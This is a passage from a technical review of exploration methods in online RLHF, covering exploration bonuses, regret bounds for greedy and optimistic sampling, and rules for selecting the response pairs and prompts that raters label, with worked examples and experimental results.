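This is XPO's extra term with the opposite sign, so it makes the reference policy's typical responses more likely. Its maximum is zero, reached when the policy equals the reference policy. In the three-response example, the term is −3.15 for the policy that writes the rare response C 75% of the time. Giving familiar responses high scores is the easiest way to raise a value that includes the penalty, because the policy hardly has to change to get them.

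The General Exploratory Bonus offsets this pull by adding a term to the reward. In practice, the term averages a quantity that falls as the policy's probability rises, such as $-\pi$ or $1/\pi$, over responses from the reference policy. Li and colleagues apply it only to the rejected response in each pair so that it doesn't suppress preferred ones. Like XPO's term, it doesn't track which responses raters have compared.

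They tested three versions over three rounds of training with a reward model as the rater. The table gives win rates against the starting model. The Hellinger distance is another measure of how much two distributions differ.

| Penalty and model | No bonus | Uncorrected bonus | Corrected bonus, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, Mistral | 78.4% | 78.4% | 79.7–81.0% |
| KL, Llama-3-8B | 73.1% | 73.1% | 74.3–75.0% |
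| Hellinger, Mistral | 72.7% | 71.5% | 74.0–75.7% |
| Hellinger, Llama-3-8B | 71.1% | 68.2% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Forward KL, Mistral | 51.1% | 47.5% | 51.7–52.8% |
| Forward KL, Llama-3-8B | 67.4% | 68.0% | 67.7–68.9% |

The uncorrected bonus lowers the win rate in three of the four cases where, in theory, it should pull towards the reference policy. The corrected bonus raises the win rate in every row, though usually by only one or two points. Its advantage over existing methods under the KL penalty is less clear, since XPO reached 79.7% on Mistral and SELM 74.2% on Llama, each close to the weakest corrected version on the same model. The responses were also barely more varied, with 84.2% to 84.5% of four-word sequences distinct, compared with 84.2% without a bonus.

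In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained on mathematics problems that the starting model rarely solved. They removed about 5,000 problems that the model could solve within two attempts, kept the remaining 12,000, and used a program to check the answers. On three test sets, the average share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 56.9% with DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with the corrected bonus. The gain was larger than in the first experiment, which is consistent with exploration mattering most when good responses are rare, but the two experiments also used different models and sources of labels.

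### When fitted rewards are enough

Wu and colleagues prove that a learner may need no exploration bonus. Their 2025 algorithm estimates the rewards, then computes the policy that exactly maximises them under a KL penalty. It samples the first response in each pair from this policy and the second from the reference policy. They call this greedy sampling because it uses the reward estimates without adjustment, although the policy still chooses its responses at random.

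The proof for rewards between 0 and 1 has three main steps:

1. The shortfall of a policy is at most $1/\beta$ times an average *squared* reward error. The objective is flat near its maximum, so small errors cost very little. At $\beta=1$, an error of 0.01 costs at most 0.0001.
2. Every policy that could be optimal gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. This is the key step. It means that accuracy on the reference policy's responses limits the error everywhere else, and that no response disappears. At $\beta=1$, a response that the reference policy writes 1% of the time keeps a probability of at least 0.37%.
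3. The squared error shrinks roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ comparisons, and these errors add up to about $\log T$ over $T$ rounds.

The resulting regret is proportional to $e^{1/\beta}\,d\,\log T$, where $d$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how long a reward function that fits all earlier comparisons can keep mispredicting new ones. Greedy sampling would also avoid the failure in Li and Yan's first example. It draws the second response in each pair from a uniform reference policy, so at least a third of the pairs include the good response.

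In simulations with six possible responses and $\beta=1$, greedy sampling learned about as fast as optimistic methods, with slightly higher regret. This is a very mild test because the reference policy still strongly influences the learner's responses at $\beta=1$.

### Logarithmic regret with other penalties

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extends the logarithmic rate to a broad family of penalties, but with deliberate exploration instead of greedy sampling. One of the paper's two algorithms adds an uncertainty bonus to the fitted reward and, like Li and Yan's method, compares responses from the current and previous policies. Its regret is proportional to $C\,d\,\log T/\beta$. The constant $C$ is 1 for the usual KL penalty, below 1 when the penalty also includes a chi-squared term, and at least 1 for forward KL.

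The second algorithm samples responses whose probabilities would change most if their rewards were slightly wrong, which avoids having to estimate uncertainty. Let $x$ be the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a response. Under the KL penalty, this sensitivity is proportional to $x$, so sampling by sensitivity is the same as sampling from the policy. With the chi-squared term, it is proportional to $x/(1+2x)$. A response that the policy has made 100 times more likely then has a sensitivity of about 0.5 instead of 100, so an error in its reward changes its probability much less.

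The algorithm mixes in pairs that contrast high and low estimated rewards, in case the current estimates are badly wrong. Its shortfall eventually shrinks as $1/T$. In simulations with ten possible responses, it did better than the optimistic algorithm. Greedy sampling was also competitive in those simulations, but *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* has no theorem for it.

In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove a regret bound for any strongly convex penalty, roughly one that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The bound grows with $(\log T)^2$ and only linearly in $1/\beta$. But they assume coverage of the features, with a constant that depends on the available responses. The 2025 proof instead derived coverage from the KL penalty, which put $e^{1/\beta}$ in its regret bound.

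### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

The positive result for greedy sampling and the warnings about reference responses assume different reward ranges. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best response beats the worst at most 73% of the time, so no comparison is very lopsided and a reference response is always a useful opponent. The problem in Li and Yan's second example becomes severe only when the range is much wider. At a range of 8, a weak response loses almost every time, so comparing good responses with it can't show which of them is better.

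The constants matter as much as the ranges. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) remove the eluder dimension from the bound for greedy sampling but add a factor of $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$. They find that greedy sampling has the better guarantee under a strong KL penalty and optimism does under a weak one. The table compares their bound for numerical feedback with the optimistic bound from *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, for a million rounds and an eluder dimension of 1,000. It omits constants and a logarithmic factor that both bounds share.

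| β | Greedy sampling | Optimism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 70 billion | 10,000 |
| 0.02 | 2 × 10⁴⁶ | 50,000 |

The greedy bound grows only logarithmically in $T$, but at $\beta=0.1$ its multiplier is already so large that the bound far exceeds anything a learner could lose in a million rounds. It therefore doesn't rule out the slow learning that Xie and colleagues proved for passive exploration with an unfavourable reference policy. Kang proves that greedy learning has bounded total regret, but this result has a similar weakness because the proof uses a probability ratio that can reach $e^{2B/\beta}$ when rewards are at most $B$ in size.

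The algorithm in the optimistic column looks much better, but it needs an accurate uncertainty estimate for every response, which nobody can compute for a large language model. XPO and similar methods don't need that estimate, but they lose the logarithmic rate. SE-POPO's theorem isn't directly comparable with either column because it measures reward without the penalty.

At the values of $\beta$ common in practice, these theorems give no reason to rule out a bonus, but they also don't show that any particular bonus is worth adding. The evidence is firmer on how to choose the second response. In DEPO's ablation and the SE-POPO test, drawing it from the current policy worked better than including a reference response in the pair, though both tests used a language model that had already improved. Reference responses are still a useful safeguard early in training, or when the policy may have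 stopped producing some good responses.

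## Choosing which pair of responses raters compare

A project can also explore through query selection, without changing how the language model trains. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The model samples $N$ candidate responses to a prompt.
2. An ensemble, usually of small output heads, scores every candidate.
3. A selection rule uses those scores to pick two candidates, and a rater compares them.
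4. The heads train on the new labels before the next batch of prompts.

Sixteen candidate responses make 120 possible pairs and 100 make 4,950, so a rater sees very few of them. Researchers disagree about how much the rule for choosing pairs matters. Two studies from Google DeepMind report that their rules greatly reduced the number of labels needed, but two other groups found in 2026 that familiar rules did no better than random choice, and sometimes worse.

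### Four rules applied to the same scores

Suppose a model has written four responses and three heads have given them these rewards:

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.7 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 |

Random choice ignores the scores, so each of the six pairs has the same chance.

Boltzmann exploration needs only one reward estimate $r$ per response, and here we can use the average. It draws two different responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$. At a high temperature $\tau$ the choice is nearly random, and at a low one it nearly always picks the two highest-scoring responses. With $\tau=0.1$, it sends raters A and C about 97% of the time, so they seldom see B, even though one head ranks it first.

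Infomax is the rule that Christiano and colleagues used for clips of movement. It picks the pair whose predicted preference has the largest variance across the heads, here numbered by $z$:

$$\max_{y,\,y'}\;\mathrm{Var}_z\!\left[\frac{e^{r_z(y)}}{e^{r_z(y)}+e^{r_z(y')}}\right].$$

| Pair | Chance that the first wins, by head | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 98%, 95%, 27% | 0.163 |
| A and C | 73%, 98%, 50% | 0.058 |
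| A and D | 99%, 88%, 95% | 0.003 |
| B and C | 5%, 73%, 73% | 0.156 |
| B and D | 73%, 27%, 98% | 0.131 |
| C and D | 98%, 12%, 95% | 0.240 |

Infomax therefore sends C and D. The label would count heavily against at least one head, but no head ranks either response first, so it wouldn't directly help to find the best response to this prompt. (The pseudocode in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* leaves out the exponentials. This must be a slip, because rewards of 1 and −2 would then give a probability of −1.)

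Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. Double Thompson sampling uses this method to choose two different responses. It picks a head at random and takes the response that head scores highest, then keeps picking heads at random until one scores a different response highest. Heads 1 and 2 score A highest and head 3 scores B highest, so the rater compares A with B.

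Wu and Liu (2016) devised this rule in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* for a fixed list of options that users compare two at a time. They proved that its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Their version also uses confidence bounds to drop options that are probably not the winner, a step they call essential. In their example, option 1 beats each of the others 50.1% of the time, while option 2 always beats every option except option 1. Without the bounds, a learner can keep choosing option 2 for a long time because it seems to win more comparisons.

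The language model version drops the bounds, so the proof no longer applies. But this particular trap can't occur when each head gives every response a single score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that beats option 2 also beats everything option 2 beats, at least as often as option 2 does.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes a hybrid rule. In its exploratory mode, the rule pairs the current best response with the one whose chance of beating it is most uncertain. With the scores above, it would consider only the three pairs that include A and would choose A and B. It measures uncertainty the same way infomax does, but it can't choose a pair in which both responses score well below the best.

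### A fixed language model with 100 candidates

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared the four rules in 2024 using Gemini Nano, a small Google model whose weights stayed fixed. Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidates for each prompt, and the ensemble had ten heads. The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro. When it labeled the same pair twice, the two labels agreed only about 62% of the time, roughly the rate expected if it chose one of the responses with 75% probability each time.

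The final test also used 100 candidates per prompt. For each of 2,048 new prompts, the simulated rater compared the candidate that the learned reward model scored highest with an ordinary response from Gemini Nano. This avoided reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute and has many settings. It also meant that the reward model only had to get the top of the ranking right.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed only about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that passive exploration reached after 30,000. Boltzmann exploration worked best at low temperatures and was the strongest rule that used a single reward estimate, but it was well behind double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling too. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax may keep collecting information that doesn't help identify good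 responses, as it does with C and D in the example.

They also followed one prompt through training. Double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration ended up with different best responses, and the simulated rater preferred the one from double Thompson sampling 57.5% of the time. At times, the reward models under both rules predicted that the rater would prefer the other response. Under double Thompson sampling, the range of plausible estimates for that 57.5% always extended above 50%, and the prediction eventually recovered. The Boltzmann reward model still had the order wrong after 40,000 labels. This is only one prompt, but it shows how a reward model can stay wrong when the rule for choosing pairs doesn't use uncertainty estimates.

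The saving grew with the number of labels over the range tested, though the researchers call the trend inconclusive. Every rule's win rate levelled off, which they attribute to the reward model's limited capacity, since only its small heads learned from the labels while the network beneath them stayed frozen. Using more than about ten heads made little difference.

### Testing whether the uncertainty estimates are good

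Infomax and double Thompson sampling both depend on the heads disagreeing where labels are scarce and agreeing where they are plentiful. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives a general description of networks that can behave this way. An epistemic neural network has an extra input $z$, called the epistemic index, which is drawn at random. If the output for a response changes with $z$, that variation represents epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble is a simple case in which $z$ is the number of the head.

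The standard measure of a prediction is its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Log loss on one label at a time can't test epistemic uncertainty. In the first section's example, every head in one ensemble predicts 50% for a pair, while in another ensemble half the heads predict 95% and half predict 5%. Both ensembles average 50%, so both have a log loss of 0.69 on any single label.

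The difference appears when the ensembles have to predict several labels together. The joint prediction averages over $z$ only after multiplying the probabilities of the separate labels:

$$\hat P(c_1,\dots,c_m)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\prod_{i=1}^{m} P(c_i\mid z)\right].$$

The joint log loss is $-\log\hat P$ for the labels the raters gave. If two raters judge the same pair, the first ensemble gives each combination of answers a 25% probability. The second gives 45% to each combination in which the raters agree and 5% to each in which they disagree. The table shows the average joint loss.

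| True preference for the first response | All heads predict 50% | Half predict 95%, half 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.39 | 1.92 |
| 95% | 1.39 | 1.01 |

The second ensemble scores better if raters have a strong preference that the labels haven't yet revealed, and worse if they are equally likely to choose either response. Joint log loss therefore penalises both missing uncertainty and false uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that a network with a small loss on single labels can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a small joint loss ensures nearly optimal decisions.

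An experiment in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) supports this. It used several kinds of network to choose repeatedly among 1,000 options with unknown rewards. How well a network chose was correlated with the quality of its joint predictions on a separate benchmark (0.73), but not with the quality of its single predictions (−0.01). In related tests, ensembles whose members differed only in their random starting weights explored about as badly as a single network. Adding a different fixed random function to each member greatly improved exploration.

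Comparisons for the joint test need to be chosen carefully, because two picked at random usually have little to do with each other. Knowing the answer to one then barely helps predict the answer to the other, so even a good ensemble gains no advantage. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* that in a simple prediction problem with five or more input dimensions, 10,000 random inputs were too few to clearly separate an ideal predictor from one that always answers 50%. Their remedy, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and fills a list of ten with repeats of those two. It uses two inputs because, with only one, a predictor that treats all inputs as the same would get a perfect score.

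Dwaracherla and colleagues applied this test to their reward models. The single model and the ensemble did about equally well on individual labels, but the ensemble had a much lower joint loss. This is evidence that the disagreement among the ensemble's members was informative, though it doesn't show which selection rule uses that disagreement best.

### Updating the language model after every 64 labels

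Asghari and colleagues included several of the same researchers, and their 2026 experiment let the language model learn as well. It used a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and mathematics. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared four training schemes:

| Scheme | Source of the responses | Updates | Choice of pair |
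|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all the labels | Two samples |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | From scratch every 25,600 labels | Two samples |
| Online | Current model | After every 64 labels | Random two of 16 |
| Information-directed | Current model | After every 64 labels | Infomax pair of 16 |

The information-directed scheme uses an ensemble of 100 members only to choose pairs. The policy trains on a single point estimate of the reward, which comes from one head. Each ensemble member adds the outputs of two small networks to this estimate, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. The random networks make the members differ from the start, and training can cancel those differences only where there are labels. The ensemble increases the total number of parameters by less than 5%.

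The information-directed scheme needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues measured win rates against the starting model on 1,000 prompts that none of the schemes had trained on. The same simulator was used to label the training data and to compute the win rates, so the result does not show how much people would like the method's responses.

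### How much of the saving comes from choosing pairs

The tenfold saving comes from online updating and infomax together. The cleanest comparison is between the two online schemes, which differ only in how they choose pairs and in the shape of the reward head. The researchers found that the new head did not help the other schemes. Infomax had a higher win rate than plain online training, so the way it chooses pairs did contribute. Periodic and plain online training both helped but did not close the gap, according to a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*.

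Fresh responses explain only part of the difference between the offline and plain online schemes, because the two also train their policies differently. When the offline scheme trains its policy, it scores two random responses to each prompt. The online schemes also train on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 candidates, and after each batch of labels they do the same on 64 new prompts without asking the rater for more labels. Each label therefore affects more policy training. An offline scheme with the same policy updates would show how much of the gain depends on fresh labels.

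A separate reward model makes this extra training possible. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, as DPO does. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with the online scheme.

### The small term that prevents collapse

As mentioned earlier, Asghari and colleagues add a small constant to the training signal to prevent collapse. They call it an affirmative nudge. For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the update changes the log probability of $y$ in proportion to

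$$p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted preference and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders. If the better response should win 70% of the time, the signals without $\epsilon$ are +0.2 for that response and −0.2 for the other. With $\epsilon=0.05$, an invented value, they become +0.25 and −0.15. Two equally good responses now each get a slight push upwards instead of none.

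The nudge is a practical fix, and this explanation of it is inferred from the update rule. Lowering a response's probability raises the probability of other text, some of which the policy has never sampled and the reward model has never scored. Every token in a sampled response was among the five most likely at its step. A constant upward nudge to all sampled responses therefore tends to move probability from the excluded tokens to those five, which would keep the policy closer to text that it samples and the reward model scores.

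This may be necessary because the KL penalty protects the policy only weakly over a long run. The penalty measures distance from a moving average of the policy's own recent weights. That average follows the policy, and nothing in the update ties the policy permanently to its starting model.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need a million labels to match offline training on a billion. This figure comes from fitting a curve to each scheme's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels:

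$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and $b$ sets how quickly the share of losses shrinks as labels are added. If $b$ is 0.1, ten times as many labels cut that share by about a fifth.

The projected saving depends mostly on the ratio between the two values of $b$. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed scheme as for offline training. With a ratio of 1.8 and the same saving at 20,000 labels, the saving at a million would be about 230-fold. The projection also requires the offline curve to hold up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the experiment.

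The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving is a guess based on how two curves might continue. Both curves approach a win rate of 100%, whereas every win rate in the 2024 study levelled off. If the information-directed scheme levelled off first, the saving would stop growing and then shrink. Offline training could also level off first, in which case no number of labels would let it match the scheme's win rate.

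### Why infomax lasted in one study and faded in the other

The two results don't directly conflict. Infomax fell behind double Thompson sampling in the first study and beat random pairs in the second, which did not test double Thompson sampling. Infomax might have lost to it there too, but the second experiment differed in several ways that probably suited infomax. No one has tested these differences separately, so the explanations below are inferences.

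The most important difference is probably that the later study updated the language model during training. In the 2024 study, Gemini Nano kept producing the same mixture of good and bad responses, so infomax could keep choosing bad ones for raters to label. In the later study, training made bad responses rarer, so infomax had fewer of them to choose. Updating the policy thus kept some labels from going to bad responses, as double Thompson sampling does by concentrating on likely winners.

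The studies also used the reward model differently. The earlier one used it to pick the best of 100 responses, which depends only on the top of the ranking. The policy updates in the later study also use the lowest-scoring candidate and the predicted size of each preference. A label comparing two mediocre responses is more useful in the later study because it can correct a signal that the policy will train on.

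Infomax may also have had better uncertainty estimates in the second study. It chooses the pairs with the largest estimated variance, so it is likely to choose pairs whose variance is overestimated by chance. The first study searched 4,950 pairs with ten heads, which left many chances for such errors. The second searched 120 pairs with 100 heads, and the network beneath the heads also learned from the labels. Running double Thompson sampling in the second setup, or infomax in the first with 16 candidates and 100 heads, would help separate these explanations.

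### Two studies in which familiar rules did not help

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with active selection in online DPO, using models of up to seven billion parameters and several automatic judges. Active selection gave almost no improvement in win rate and made each cycle of selection and training about 20 times slower. It did seem to stabilise one weak model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs, that model lost an average of 10 to 12 points on standard benchmarks under two of the judges, and active selection prevented the loss. But the standard deviations were 14 to 16 points, so a few collapsed runs probably account for most of the difference.

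Their rule first picked prompts on which the policy's responses were unpredictable, then picked the pair with the largest gap in the reward that the policy itself encodes. This differs from both infomax and double Thompson sampling. The rule had no ensemble, so it could not separate epistemic uncertainty from ordinary variety in the responses. It also had no separate reward model, so each label trained the policy only on the two responses in that pair. The result is a good reason to include random choice as a baseline, but it doesn't contradict Asghari and colleagues.

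*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct challenge because it tested infomax and double Thompson sampling themselves. Thirty language models, from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 60,000 prompts. A selection rule used an ensemble to pick two answers to each prompt, and a large language model judged them. Melikidze and colleagues then used each resulting dataset to train an eight-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gains over the untrained starting point in percentage points. The policy's gains are averaged over four benchmarks.

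| How the pair was chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model against a 0.6-billion one | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, double Thompson sampling produced a worse policy and a worse reward model than random choice did. Infomax also produced a worse policy than random choice, but the difference between their reward models was within noise.

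The two new rules, double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, look for pairs with a large gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws one response that may be the best and another that may be the worst. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. With the four responses at the start of this section, both would favour A and D, the pair that infomax ranks last. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs.

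Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling identified strong answers but paired them with each other, which left too little contrast for training. Contrast matters for DPO because the policy learns directly from the two responses in each pair. In the 2024 study, however, the purpose of a close comparison between two strong answers was to help a reward model later choose among 100 candidates. The pairs in the last row of the table need no rater, because the method assumes that the larger model's answer is better. They produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model, which suggests that much of DPO's gain comes from contrast and not from resolving uncertainty.

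Oh and colleagues also tried to select pairs with a large gap in quality, but such gaps were easier to find here because the candidate responses came from models of very different sizes, rather than all from one small policy.

Infomax may have done badly partly because of how Melikidze and colleagues implemented it. They gave each response its own range of plausible rewards and chose the pair whose ranges left the preference most uncertain. Suppose three heads score two near-identical answers, and the first head gives both a 1, the second gives both a 2 and the third gives both a 3. Every head then predicts a 50% preference, so the variance across heads is zero and the infomax of the DeepMind studies would ignore the pair. With separate ranges of one standard deviation, from 1 to 3 for each answer, the predicted preference could be anywhere from 12% to 88%, so the pair looks highly informative.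 Separate ranges discard the connection between the two rewards, which joint log loss tests for. Melikidze and colleagues' version of double Thompson sampling has the same weakness, because it draws each response's reward independently from its own range instead of taking all the rewards from one head.

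## Choosing which prompts deserve a human label

A project with 100,000 prompts and money for 1,000 labels has to leave nearly all of its prompts unlabelled. Most projects choose the prompts at random, so most labels go to the most common kinds of prompt and a rare kind may get none. A good rule for choosing which pairs of responses to compare doesn't help with prompts that no rater sees.

### What random prompts can miss

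Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that choosing prompts at random can leave a large shortfall. Their example has $N$ prompts, each with one better and one worse response. The reward is linear in two features, and $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features. One prompt is rare and all the others are ordinary:

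$$z_{\text{ordinary}} = (1,\,0), \qquad z_{\text{rare}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \theta^* = \alpha\left(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

With the true weights $\theta^*$, the better response leads by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

Suppose raters label $T$ random prompts, with $T$ much smaller than $N$. They will probably never see the rare prompt, and $\alpha$ is large enough that they will probably pick the better response every time. The labels then show only that the first feature is good, and among weight vectors no longer than $\theta^*$, $(\alpha, 0)$ fits them best. These weights rank the responses to ordinary prompts correctly. On the rare prompt they score the worse response higher by $\alpha/2$, so a policy that picks the top-scoring response loses $\alpha/2$ there.

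Das and colleagues set $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, which makes the probability of this failure at least $1-2T/N$. With 100,000 prompts and 1,000 labels, this probability is at least 98%, and the loss is about 11.5. One correct label on the rare prompt would fix the ranking.

The loss is this large only on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 100,000 prompts, it is about 0.0001. The theorem is a good reason to look for rare prompts when a mistake on one could do serious harm, such as a question about a drug overdose. It doesn't show that choosing prompts at random produces a bad policy overall.

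Das and colleagues' method, active preference optimization (APO), picks the prompt and pair whose feature difference the existing labels cover worst. It measures coverage much as DEPO's bonus does, but gives less weight to lopsided comparisons. In the example, APO would reach the rare prompt by its second query. Das and colleagues prove that APO's shortfall on the worst prompt shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, but the bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. In their own example that factor is about 100,000, so the bound is useless for 1,000 labels even though APO works.

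The researchers tested a batched version of APO on GPT-2, which continued film reviews while a sentiment classifier supplied the labels. A reward model trained on the 5% of pairs that APO chose from a pool of 5,000 was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In a second test, on dialogue, the policy trained with APO beat the one trained on random pairs 60% of the time. But more than half of the pairs in that test's pool had nearly equal rewards, a mixture the researchers expected to put random selection at a disadvantage.

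### Planning the comparisons in advance

Statisticians call the general problem optimal design: deciding which measurements to make so that the estimates are as precise as possible. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, apply it to preference labels. For pairs of responses, their method gives each prompt $i$ a share $\pi_i$ of the labels and chooses the shares that maximise

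$$\log\det\Big(\sum_i \pi_i\, z_i z_i^\top\Big).$$

The matrix is the earlier $\Lambda$ divided by the number of labels. A larger determinant means a smaller volume of weights is consistent with the labels.

Suppose the two responses differ by one unit of detail in 1,000 prompts and by one unit of humour in one other prompt. A thousand random labels would include about one on humour, so the standard errors would be at least 0.06 for detail and 2 for humour. The determinant here is the product of the two shares of the labels, which is largest when the shares are equal. With 500 labels on each quality, both standard errors can be as low as 0.09.

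That plan would show raters the same joke 500 times. This works in the theory, where the features fully describe a response. With real text, 500 opinions on one joke mostly show how much people like that joke, so a project would do better to write more prompts that call for humour.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the shares with the largest determinant also minimise the largest uncertainty across prompts. However large the pool, an optimal plan never needs more than $d(d+1)/2$ different prompts for $d$ features, which is 5,050 for 100 features. In simulations with 2,000 questions from each of two datasets, their method needed 150 queries on one and 300 on the other to match the ranking error that the closest competitor reached with 500 and 1,000. The simulated raters followed a reward that was exactly linear in the features the method used, which favours this approach.

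The plan doesn't depend on any labels, so a project can send the whole batch to raters at once, but the plan can't adapt to their answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes adaptive versions that use earlier answers to choose each comparison. It adds that a project can choose the rater too, since a reliable person's answer to the same question is more informative.

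### Leaving settled comparisons alone

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that optimal design depends on the width of the range of plausible reward differences, but not on where that range lies. If the whole range is above zero, the order of the two responses is already settled. They define a pair's remaining uncertainty as the half-width of its range minus the size of its estimated difference, and send raters the pair with the most remaining uncertainty.

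| Pair | Estimated difference | Plausible range | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 ± 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.2 ± 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 ± 1.5 | −0.7 to 2.3 | 0.7 |

Choosing by width alone gives A, even though its order is not in doubt. Choosing the estimate closest to zero gives B, and Zhao and Jun's rule gives C.

Their rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based on width. Suppose there are $d$ pairs that each depend on a separate feature, and the true reward difference is 1 for all but one pair, which has a small difference $\varepsilon$. A rule based on width keeps labelling every pair until it has settled the last one, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Their rule drops each pair once its order is clear and needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring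 constants and logarithms. They also prove that the main term in the label count of a more elaborate algorithm is within a constant factor of the minimum possible, as long as no preference is too lopsided.

The simple rule produced more accurate reward models than five alternatives on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a frozen language model and a linear reward head. Optimal design did well early and then improved slowly, while picking the estimates closest to zero started slowly and later caught up. When the reward models chose the best of eight responses, the simple rule's advantage over optimal design was smaller, and some of the margins of error included zero.

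Zhao and Jun count every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad, however little the order matters. In the example, about half of the 200 labels go to a pair that raters split 52.5% to 47.5%, and ordering that pair wrongly lowers a policy's reward by only 0.1. Those labels are worth collecting if the goal is to rank every response correctly, but a team that only wants a better policy could probably use them elsewhere.

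### SEA: letting the reward model label some pairs

A prompt without a human label can still help train the policy if the reward model supplies a label. SEA, the method in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, uses an ensemble to do this. The current policy writes several responses, and SEA picks one by Thompson sampling. When the raters are paid, SEA pairs that response with the one whose comparison against it is hardest to predict. It picks both responses by Thompson sampling when the raters are live users, who would otherwise have to read weaker answers. A rater labels a fixed share of the pairs, and randomly chosen members of the ensemble label the rest.

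On Reddit summaries, with a reward model as the rater, SEA needed a fifth to a half as many queries as passive online training. In an ablation on the smallest model (one billion parameters), adding the machine-labelled pairs to active selection produced a better policy than active selection alone. But SEA uses the same share for every kind of prompt, so a rater may judge prompts that the reward model already handles well.

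### AERO: sending contested prompts to the rater

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, let disagreement within the ensemble decide who labels each prompt. After eight initial batches that go entirely to the rater, each batch of 128 prompts goes through five steps:

1. The current policy writes 20 responses to each prompt.
2. Each of 20 reward heads votes for the response it scores highest.
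3. The program measures how divided the votes are and sets a threshold for the batch.
4. Above the threshold, a rater compares two responses chosen much as in SEA. Below it, the ensemble labels the pair whose result it predicts most confidently.
5. The reward model trains on the rater's labels only, and the policy trains on both kinds with DPO.

The measure of division is vote entropy,

$$-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,$$

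where $p_j$ is the share of heads that vote for response $j$. The threshold comes from Otsu's method, which image-processing programs use to separate dark pixels from light ones. It tries every way of cutting the sorted scores in two and keeps the one with the largest value of $w_0w_1(u_0-u_1)^2$, where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of prompts in the two groups and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their average scores. With ten heads and six prompts, the result might look like this:

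| Votes | Vote entropy | Who labels it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Reward model |
| 10 | 0 | Reward model |
| 9–1 | 0.33 | Reward model |
| 5–5 | 0.69 | Rater |
| 7–2–1 | 0.80 | Rater |
| 4–3–3 | 1.09 | Rater |

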